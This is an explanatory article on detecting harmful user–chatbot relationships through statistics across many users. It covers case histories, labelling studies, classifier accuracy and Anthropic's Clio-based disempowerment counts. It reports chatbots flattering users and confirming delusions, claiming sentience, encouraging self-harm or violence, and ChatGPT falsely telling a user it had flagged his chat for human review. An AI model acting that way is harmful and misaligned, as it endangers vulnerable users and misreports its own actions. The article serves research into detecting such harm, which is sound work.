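# Using Statistics Across Many Users to Detect Harmful Relationships Between People and Chatbots

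## What can go wrong between a person and a chatbot, and what the provider can see

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to produce a plausible continuation of its input. People use general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for work, everyday questions and talking about their troubles. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character with a name and a personality, which users return to much as they would to a friend or partner. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million users, according to the OpenAI figure cited in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

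Some people run into serious trouble with chatbots. In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's agreement strengthen each other over a conversation. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations. Radicalization is movement towards accepting or planning violence for a cause or grievance, which a chatbot can contribute to. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot, holds every user's conversations, so in principle it could compare them and pick out the users who seem to be in danger. How well this can work depends on how much of the danger shows up in the conversations.

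### Three cases

Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over about 300 hours. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the replies encouraged these ideas. When Brooks grew suspicious, ChatGPT produced messages claiming that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company who studied the whole exchange, that ChatGPT could not do this.

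Nearly everything that mattered in this case was in text that OpenAI had. Adler says the company already had software that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that nobody had connected the signal to the rest of its safety work. Brooks also described the harm to OpenAI's support staff and enclosed excerpts, but got largely generic answers, some about personalization settings. The chat log was less informative about his medical history (he had no earlier mental illness) and about how he broke free, which he did after about three weeks with the help of Gemini, a chatbot whose logs belong to Google.

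Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI since April 2023 and had grown attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, says that he received romantic messages, at least one of which urged him to stay "loyal", and that when he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the replies kept returning to the subject. His mother sued, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The claims about the messages therefore remain the family's allegations.

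His parents, by contrast, saw his grades fall and saw him quit the junior varsity basketball team and shut himself in his room. They found him a tutor and a therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, says in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that she discovered the relationship with the chatbot only after his death. Police found conversations with it when they examined his phone, as KVIA reported. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Post Millennial, he had written in a private journal that he "could not go a single day without" the character. So the company had the messages, while the family saw the falling grades and the abandoned sport, which would show an observer that the attachment was harming him. In September 2025 Garcia told a Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), that she still had not seen her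 son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

On Christmas morning 2021 a police officer came upon Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika and created a companion named Sarai. The judge, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, went through the messages by date:

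- On 5 December, three days after joining, Chail wrote that he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him.
- On 11 December he wrote that he would probably die achieving his purpose. The reply was that his purpose was to live.
- On 17 December he wrote: "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family."
- On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and the reply reassured him that this would be all right.
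- On 24 December he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai's replies first opposed this and then agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

Someone reading the log would have seen an explicit statement of intent eight days before the attempt, but could easily have taken the whole conversation for a game. The app offered role play, the chatbot had proposed some on 9 December, and the user called himself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*.

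The evidence that Chail was not playing a game came from outside the chat. He had conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened his Replika account. He had the weapon sent to a workplace and told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. He did not tell doctors until after his arrest that he had heard voices since childhood. The psychiatrists had the messages and still disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. The prosecution's expert saw very little sign of psychosis in the chat and thought he had not been, but allowed that the supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions. Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail thought he had been psychotic, and Hilliard accepted that he had lost touch with reality by the day of the attempt. The chatbot also influenced him in the other direction, as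 Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered the message that his purpose was to live.

### How belief and agreement feed each other

Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers tune their models on users' feedback and users often prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot she is having doubts about the flu shot. Two stories are in the news that day, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and one about a child who had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would mention one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction, because it fits her doubts, or invents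 a study that did find a link. She becomes a little more worried, her next message is more likely to express that worry, and the chatbot fits its next reply to that message. This can happen even if the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything. In the paper's simulations, even a perfectly rational user could end up sure of something false.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) worked from a real transcript. Their patient, a man in his thirties, asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", and it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him he was not broken but "expanding". Other replies discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he refused it.

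Such a transcript does not prove that the chatbot made the man ill. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and had then slept about five hours in six nights, and Shah and Morrin judged the drugs to be the more likely cause. Other case reports also include possible causes besides the chatbot. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a woman of 26 who became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. They concluded from the logs that the chatbot had helped the delusion to form. But she was also taking prescription stimulants and had gone 36 hours without sleep, and she fell ill again three months later largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a girl of 13 whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her doctors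 also found a family history of mood disorder, a probable viral illness and high caffeine intake.

Illness can also come before chatbot use and drive it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, had a patient for whom the order seemed reversed. She relied on a chatbot more and more over several months, using it for several hours a day and often late at night, and then became convinced that her husband was secretly writing its replies. They still warn that loneliness or early psychosis may lead people to seek out chatbots.

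The largest set of cases here comes from hospital records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made psychosis worse, according to clinicians' notes. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and set off symptoms in 3 previously healthy patients. These judgments are based on the notes, without the chat logs, and Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation.

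Whether heavy chatbot use causes a person's illness or results from it matters less for detection than it would in a lawsuit. One psychiatrist in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and thought that monitoring might predict a relapse. If that pattern holds up, the increase is a warning sign whichever came first. The cause matters more when the provider decides how to respond, because making the chatbot less agreeable may do little for someone whose illness it didn't cause.

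### What the provider holds and what it lacks

What a provider stores depends on the product, its settings and how long the company keeps data. The provider typically has some or all of the following.

| What the provider holds | What it may reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the messages | Beliefs, plans, distress, and how the chatbot answered | Whether the user means it or is writing fiction |
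| Length and frequency of conversations | Growing or very heavy use | What the user has given up to make time for it |
| Time of day | Long sessions at night | Whether the user sleeps at other hours |
| Memory (details that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next) | Names, worries and beliefs that keep coming back | Anything the user never typed or has deleted |
| Account links, such as an email address, payment card or device | Accounts that probably belong to one person | Accounts under other details, or several people sharing one |

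A provider can see more of a person's conversations with a chatbot than an outsider normally can. A Stanford study of such conversations had 19 chat logs to work with. Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient had asked for flattery in another chat they never saw, though OpenAI might have been able to check.

Sometimes a chat log contains the only evidence that a user is in danger. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts over several months. NPR reports that her parents, best friend and therapist did not know, and that her family learned of the conversations only when the friend looked through her laptop.

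The provider sees little of a user's life outside the chat. It does not know about a diagnosis unless the user mentions one, and even then cannot easily confirm it. It does not see the user's work, school, family or sleep, or what the user does on other companies' services. If someone has two accounts, their history can be split between them. Hours of use are a weak substitute for this information because, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with heavy reliance. Researchers who want to know how users are doing have to ask them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a project that analyzed ChatGPT conversations but also surveyed roughly 4,000 users and ran a 28-day trial with 981 people.

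### Counting a harm and judging a person

Cross-user statistics are anything that a provider computes from many users' conversations. The phrase covers two jobs that people often confuse.

One use of statistics across many users is to measure how common a harm is in a population. OpenAI did this when it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bergson and colleagues did it with hospital records. Such counts don't require identifying the people affected.

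The other use of statistics is to compare one person with a norm. The provider works out what is usual, such as hours of use per week or the share of messages sent after midnight, and measures how far a particular user departs from it. The result is tied to a name or an account, so a mistake affects a particular person. The comparison also measures only how unusual someone is, so a novelist who drafts with a chatbot all day would stand out on hours but might be perfectly well.

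Both jobs usually rely on a classifier, a model that reads text and assigns it to a category, often with a score. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the system raises a flag, an automated mark indicating that a conversation or account may show harm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 are actually in a delusional spiral.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a spiral | 16 | 4 | 20 |
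| Not in a spiral | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of users who are actually harmed, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unaffected users that it does not flag, 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases, 16 of 65, or about 25%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from users' true condition, but the provider has only the flag when it must decide whether to act, and precision is the chance that the flag is right.

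The same table shows why counting affected users differs from identifying them. Treating all 65 flagged users as affected would give more than three times the true number. The provider can correct this estimate if it knows from earlier tests that its detector flags 5% of unaffected users and 80% of affected ones. If nobody were affected, 1,000 users would produce about 50 flags. Each affected user adds 0.75 to the expected total, because their chance of being flagged is 0.80 instead of 0.05. The 65 flags are 15 more than 50, and 15 divided by 0.75 gives the correct count of 20 affected users. But to find the 16 affected users among the 65 flagged, someone still has to review each of the 65.

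## Defining the harms and finding labelled cases

The example of 1,000 users assumed we knew which 20 were in a delusional spiral. In practice, someone has to decide this, using a definition clear enough that different people reading the same conversation would reach the same answer. Developers also need labelled cases, which are conversations from people who came to harm and from people who did not. They train a classifier on some of these cases and test it on the rest. If raters labelled the cases badly, the classifier learns their mistakes, and the test won't reveal them because the same raters labelled the test cases.

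### Delusion

Psychiatry at least has definitions of delusion to start from. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares those in two standard manuals. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. "AI psychosis" is not a recognized diagnosis, so there are no official criteria for a delusion that a chatbot helped to build. Au Yeung and colleagues think agreed criteria would help researchers study the same thing, but warn against defining a syndrome from anecdotes too early.

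It is hard to tell from a chat log whether a user's belief is fixed. A psychiatrist can test this by presenting contrary evidence and watching how the patient responds, but a sycophantic chatbot seldom presents any, so the log may not contain such a test. Allan Brooks stopped believing in his formula within weeks, with Gemini's help. That counts against a delusion in the strict clinical sense, but a provider would still want to find someone in his position.

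People who label chat messages therefore tend to judge what the user believes, not how firmly. The main example is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led study by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026). They label a message delusional if the user seems to believe something physically or logically impossible, or extremely implausible. They exclude jokes, fiction, hypotheticals and widely held beliefs that may be false, such as astrology and the common religions. They also exclude sexual role play unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion.

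These exclusions are sensible but leave many hard cases. The one for religion covers beliefs that many people share, so it gives little guidance on a small sect or a private mysticism. One user in the study tried to create a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. Fiction can also turn into belief within a single log. Another user began by writing stories with the chatbot and ended up convinced that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Eccentric theories are hard to label because an amateur with a mistaken idea about faster-than-light travel and a person with a delusion about it may type the same sentence. A labeller can tell them apart only by how they respond to correction.

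The belief that a chatbot is conscious is especially hard to classify. Moore and colleagues group it with delusional content, but Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. A provider that treated this belief as a symptom would flag many healthy people.

### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance on a chatbot has no comparable clinical definition. The closest thing in Au Yeung and colleagues is a description of reported cases in which people used a chatbot more and more "at the expense of sleep, self-care, work, and relationships". Those losses distinguish harmful reliance from attachment alone. Someone can talk to a companion app every night, call it a friend and miss it when it is down, and still sleep, work and see other people. There is no obvious reason to treat that attachment as a harm.

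Text shows a user's attachment much more clearly than what the user has given up for it. Moore and colleagues have codes for romantic interest, friendship and treating the chatbot as a person, but none for these sacrifices. All 19 of their users expressed friendship or partnership with the chatbot, but Moore and colleagues point out that many people who never come to harm do so too. Their code for loneliness covers remarks such as "No one understands me", which a user might write on the first day, before any attachment has formed.

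### Radicalization

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), a study of AI systems that try to influence one another, defines radicalization as a process in which beliefs become steadily more extreme, often with a growing willingness to endorse or commit violence for them. This definition is too broad for a detector because it includes people who don't support violence. It would cover a student who moves over a year from mild socialism to wanting to abolish private property but never considers violence, and a provider that flagged such people would be policing opinion.

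Limiting the definition to movement towards accepting or planning violence avoids this, but it requires more evidence, because a threat can appear in a single message while movement only shows up across messages from different dates. The code for violent thoughts in Moore and colleagues covers explicit threats, plans and wishes to hurt someone physically, and excludes games, fiction and role play. Jaswant Singh Chail's message about assassinating the Queen would count if the rater believed he meant it. However, the code covers violence for any motive, including a parent who intends to spank a child, and it identifies people only after they have stated an intention.

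So text alone can settle whether a user stated a violent intention, but not whether the user is serious.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, the Human Line Project, and others had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

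The team drew its list of codes from themes in the material and from psychiatric questionnaires, diagnostic manuals and lists of common types of delusion. The 28 codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health, and self-harm or violence. Each code has a written rule, a list of things to include and exclude, and examples. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to the speaker, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for self-harm, violence and a few others.

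By this method, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots combined, showed signs of delusion. Users expressed a delusional belief in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. One passage in a preprint of the study gives the number as 19, perhaps because it includes users who sent fewer than five romantic messages. After a romantic message from the user, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, conversations also continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same stage. Romance may keep people talking,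 or people who already plan to talk for a long time may be more inclined to be romantic.

The team found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. One sentence in the preprint gives the encouragement rate as 17%, but the preprint's figure and the team's later summary both give 33.3%, so the 17% looks like an error.

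These numbers come from only 19 users, and one user's log contains 31% of all the messages. The team averaged its main percentages across users so that this log would not dominate the results. Only two users sent five or more messages with violent thoughts.

### How far the labels can be trusted

To check the labels, Moore and colleagues drew 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Half were messages Gemini had marked, and half were chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 436 of the 560, or 77.9%.

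Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two raters who both say "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Researchers therefore use kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Of the 560 messages, Gemini marked 299 as matches and the human majority marked 191. Two raters marking messages at random at those rates would agree about 48.9% of the time. Gemini and the human majority agreed 77.9% of the time, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), which matches the reported 0.566, allowing for rounding. The human raters scored 0.613 with one another on a version of kappa for three raters. Gemini therefore agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but neither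 figure is high.

Most of Gemini's errors were false positives. It marked 116 messages that the human majority rejected, and missed only 8 of the 191 that the majority marked. The random half of the sample is closer to what a provider would see when scanning all its traffic, although it too came entirely from people who reported harm. In that half, the majority confirmed only 19 of Gemini's 49 marks, a precision of 39%.

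The codes also differ a great deal from one another, though with 20 messages for each the figures are rough.

| Code | Kappa among human raters | Gemini's marks that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User feels isolated | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| User has suicidal thoughts | 0.86 | 8 of 10 |
| User has violent thoughts | 0.79 | 8 of 10 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 0.53 | 8 of 12 |
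| User expresses romantic interest | 0.40 | 9 of 12 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 0.34 | 7 of 12 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 0.17 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot encourages violence | 0.88 | 3 of 10 |

People agree well about explicit statements of loneliness, suicidal thoughts or violent intent, but much less about delusion. This suggests that part of the problem is the definition of delusion, which a better model would not fix. The problem affects any work that uses the delusion label, including *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model of how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. For encouragement of violence, the human raters agreed with one another but Gemini was usually wrong, which casts doubt on the finding that chatbots encouraged violence a third of the time.

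For the two most serious user codes, two members of the team read every message that Gemini had marked, rather than a sample. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as suicidal (85%), but only 82 of 133 as violent (62%). These were already the messages that Gemini had classified with the highest confidence.

A bigger limitation for anyone building a detector is that the study did not apply its 28 codes to a comparison group of similar people who came to no harm. A chatbot that flatters harmed users in 70% of its messages may flatter everyone that often, and if so, flattery would not help identify the users in danger. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to the users in the study and do not separate delusional chat logs from others. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review. *DelusionEval*, a later paper by Moore, Mock and colleagues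 (2026), measures the chatbots' own part in delusions.

### Other places to find cases

Psychiatric records are useful because trained staff saw the patient. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched more than 10 million notes on 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings, and found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness.

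Aarhus University's *New research* calls the findings "only the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would miss a note that named only Replika or Gemini. But the notes can't be used to estimate the total number of cases. They also leave out anyone who never saw a psychiatrist, and they rarely record the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that a patient may tell a doctor about using a chatbot without saying what they told it.

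Support groups reach people whom hospitals miss. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had gathered through a form on its website, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters found delusions in 102 reports, and the most common theme, in 47 of them, was that the AI was conscious. Before the third rater settled disagreements, the pairs agreed about delusions with a kappa of 0.52, almost the same as the Stanford team's raters had reached on single messages. Reading a whole account therefore did not make the judgment noticeably easier, perhaps because many accounts were short and did not record how firmly the person held the belief.

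The answer also depends on who fills in the form. Reports of lost insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized that something was wrong, were 37.9 percentage points more common in accounts by other people than in users' own. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report one. But the two groups of reports may also describe different kinds of people, as 12 of the 95 first-hand accounts involved users under 18, compared with one of the 90 second-hand accounts. Nobody verified the reports, and people came forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm. The Human Line Project also supplied many of the Stanford team's users, so the two studies are not independent. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a smaller interview study, has a similar limitation because its nine users had identified themselves as having been through a spiral.

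Lawsuits can provide both the conversation and a known outcome, which few other sources do. But families sue after the worst outcomes, lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a settlement leaves the disputed facts undecided. A classifier trained on such cases would learn to recognize the last weeks before a catastrophe, but the provider would want a warning months earlier.

User surveys include people who are doing well, so they provide the comparison group that the other sources lack. Researchers can also use them to ask about sleep, friends and work. For both reasons, surveys are the best source for emotional reliance. They are much weaker for delusion, because people can lose the ability to recognize their own delusions, as the Human Line reports show. They are also weak for planned violence, because hardly anyone planning an attack would say so in a questionnaire.

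### Missing outcomes

A provider has the conversation logs but usually does not learn what happened to the user. If someone who has been writing for ten hours a day suddenly stops, they may have recovered, moved to another chatbot, gone into hospital or died, and the log looks the same in each case. Hospitals know who fell ill but do not have the logs. Even Moore and colleagues, who had both logs and users' own reports of harm, did not have diagnoses or health records.

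The gap is worst for users whom nobody has flagged. Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires knowing how many harmed users it missed, but there is little reason to look for harm among people who raised no alarm. Labelling all of these users as healthy would mislabel some of them and train the classifier to ignore the kinds of case that nobody reports.

Doctors could supply some of the missing information by asking patients, as Shah and Morrin suggest, which chatbots they use, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on work and relationships. Au Yeung and colleagues want regulators to log harms from AI much as they log the side effects of medicines. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized cases with independent researchers, including borderline ones in which worrying use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially useful for training a classifier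 to recognize alarming conversations that end well.

### The shortage of cases for radicalization

There is hardly any labelled material on radicalization through chatbots. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) discusses attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala in Finland, Tira in Israel, and Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The New Republic credits GNET with documenting at least five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots beforehand, and the magazine's own list adds Singapore and Florida, for a total of about seven cases.

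Most public information about these cases concerns planning. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Las Vegas attacker asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, and the 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. Either of them may have decided on violence before using the chatbot, as Chail had. The definition requires that a person moved towards violence while talking to a chatbot, so the label "used a chatbot before an attack" is not enough to show that a case fits.

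The conversations become public late and only in part. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that some of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats became public only through an American journalist. Such collections leave out people who drifted towards violence and then turned back, although a detector would need examples of them to learn how they differ from people who became violent.

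Researchers have more extremist material from other sources, but it does not transfer easily to real users' conversations with chatbots. *IYKYK* (2025) offers large datasets and expert-checked word lists from two extremist communities, and found that training on posts from extremist platforms made models better at spotting radical content. However, those posts use a coded language meant for fellow members, whereas Chail wrote to his Replika companion as a man in love. *XGUARD* (2025) contains 3,840 prompts generated by combining themes, formats and scenarios. They test whether a model will produce extremist content, and no real user wrote them.

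Researchers have begun to study longer exchanges. ISD (2026), a research organization that studies extremism, has examined how chatbots respond as users move from curiosity and grievance to extremist belief. This study is closer to the problem, but it tests the chatbot's replies and does not record what happened to real users. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which introduces a similar test, notes that few studies look at long conversations on these themes.

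## Counting the harms across users without identifying anyone

Labelled cases show what a harm looks like in a conversation, but not how often it occurs among ordinary users. To measure that, a provider can run a classifier over a large random sample of conversations and publish only the totals. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have published the two largest counts of this kind. These counts cover distorted beliefs, distress and reliance on the chatbot, but not radicalization.

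### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool behind Anthropic's count. A language model summarizes the conversations, so no employee has to read them. Clio works in four steps:

1. It records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language, its length and a short answer to a question like "What task did the user ask for?" The model has instructions to leave out private details.
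2. It converts each short answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts the answers into clusters of neighbours.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
4. Clio groups the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

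Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. This result is not a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's output.

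In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is weak evidence of how well a model can rate harms, because recognizing that a user is deluded is much harder than recognizing that a conversation is about cooking. It does show that Clio can sort large amounts of text, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

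The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also hides rare events. A conversation like Jaswant Singh Chail's would not appear in the results unless many others resembled it, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A provider can partly solve this by first having a classifier rate every conversation for a particular harm. It can then count cases from the ratings and use the clusters to describe whichever patterns are common enough to report.

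Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. In those runs, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. Whether Clio only counts users or also identifies them therefore depends partly on its settings and on who has access.

### 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this approach to look for what they call disempowerment in 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgments that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values.

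A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where the harms being counted were very unlikely, such as purely technical work. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. The screening also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so it probably excluded anyone openly planning an attack.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on seven measures as none, mild, moderate or severe. Three concern disempowerment itself, and the other four are "amplifying factors" that may make it more likely. Opus also summarised the behaviour it rated, and the team clustered these summaries as Clio does.

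| Measure | Example or meaning of "severe" | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Chatbot confirms a delusional belief or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | User hands moral judgment over to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | User hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | User is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 55 | about 1 in 300 |
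| Attachment | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | User cannot get through the day without the chatbot | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | User submits to the chatbot as a master or a god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These rates come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. Of the seven, severe reality distortion is the closest to a delusional spiral, and it occurs in 0.076% of conversations. In one example from the rating instructions, the chatbot tells a user over more than 40 messages that a dead mother's spirit is really speaking and that the user should follow her financial advice. Role play and reading tarot cards as a prompt for reflection do not count.

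The measure still covers more than delusion. Among conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that insists a user's former boyfriend still loves her distorts her view of reality, but few psychiatrists would call her deluded for believing it.

In one cluster of serious cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or divine beings. Claude distorted reality most often through flattering agreement and rarely through outright invention. In most of these clusters, the distortion grew during the conversation, which fits the feedback loop that Chandra and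 colleagues simulated.

Some of the clusters on reliance describe what users had lost, which is hard to find in most chat logs. One covers people who asked the chatbot what to do before almost everything they did, including "should I shower or eat first". In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. The ratings do not show whether the chatbot caused this.

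### Potential and actualized harm

Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and so has the power to do harm, though most doctors don't use it that way. Similarly, if Claude tells a user that her husband is poisoning her, the potential for harm is severe even if she closes the window, forgets about it and comes to no harm.

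Harm counts as "actualized" if the user's own words show that they adopted a false belief and acted on it (reality distortion), or that they did something on the chatbot's advice and regretted it (action distortion). The team found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualized action distortion in 0.018%. In the reality distortion cases, users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes" and then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them held on to the false belief. In the action distortion cases, users typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later regretted it.

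Opus checked a conversation for actualized harm only if it had already rated the potential for harm as moderate or severe. About 7,200 conversations met that condition for reality distortion. Roughly one in ten of these, or about 720 (0.048% of the whole sample), contained signs that the user had acted on a distorted belief.

Sharma and colleagues regard the actualized rates as lower bounds, since many users never return to report what they did. That would be right if the classifier made few false detections, but they give little evidence that it did. They adjusted the classifier's instructions until its answers matched their own judgment on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones during this process, but they give no error rate.

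### What the accuracy figures leave open

The team checked the seven severity ratings more formally by having one person rate 50 conversations on all seven measures, which gave 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. The two sets of ratings were within one severity level of each other in 96% of cases and matched exactly in 74%.

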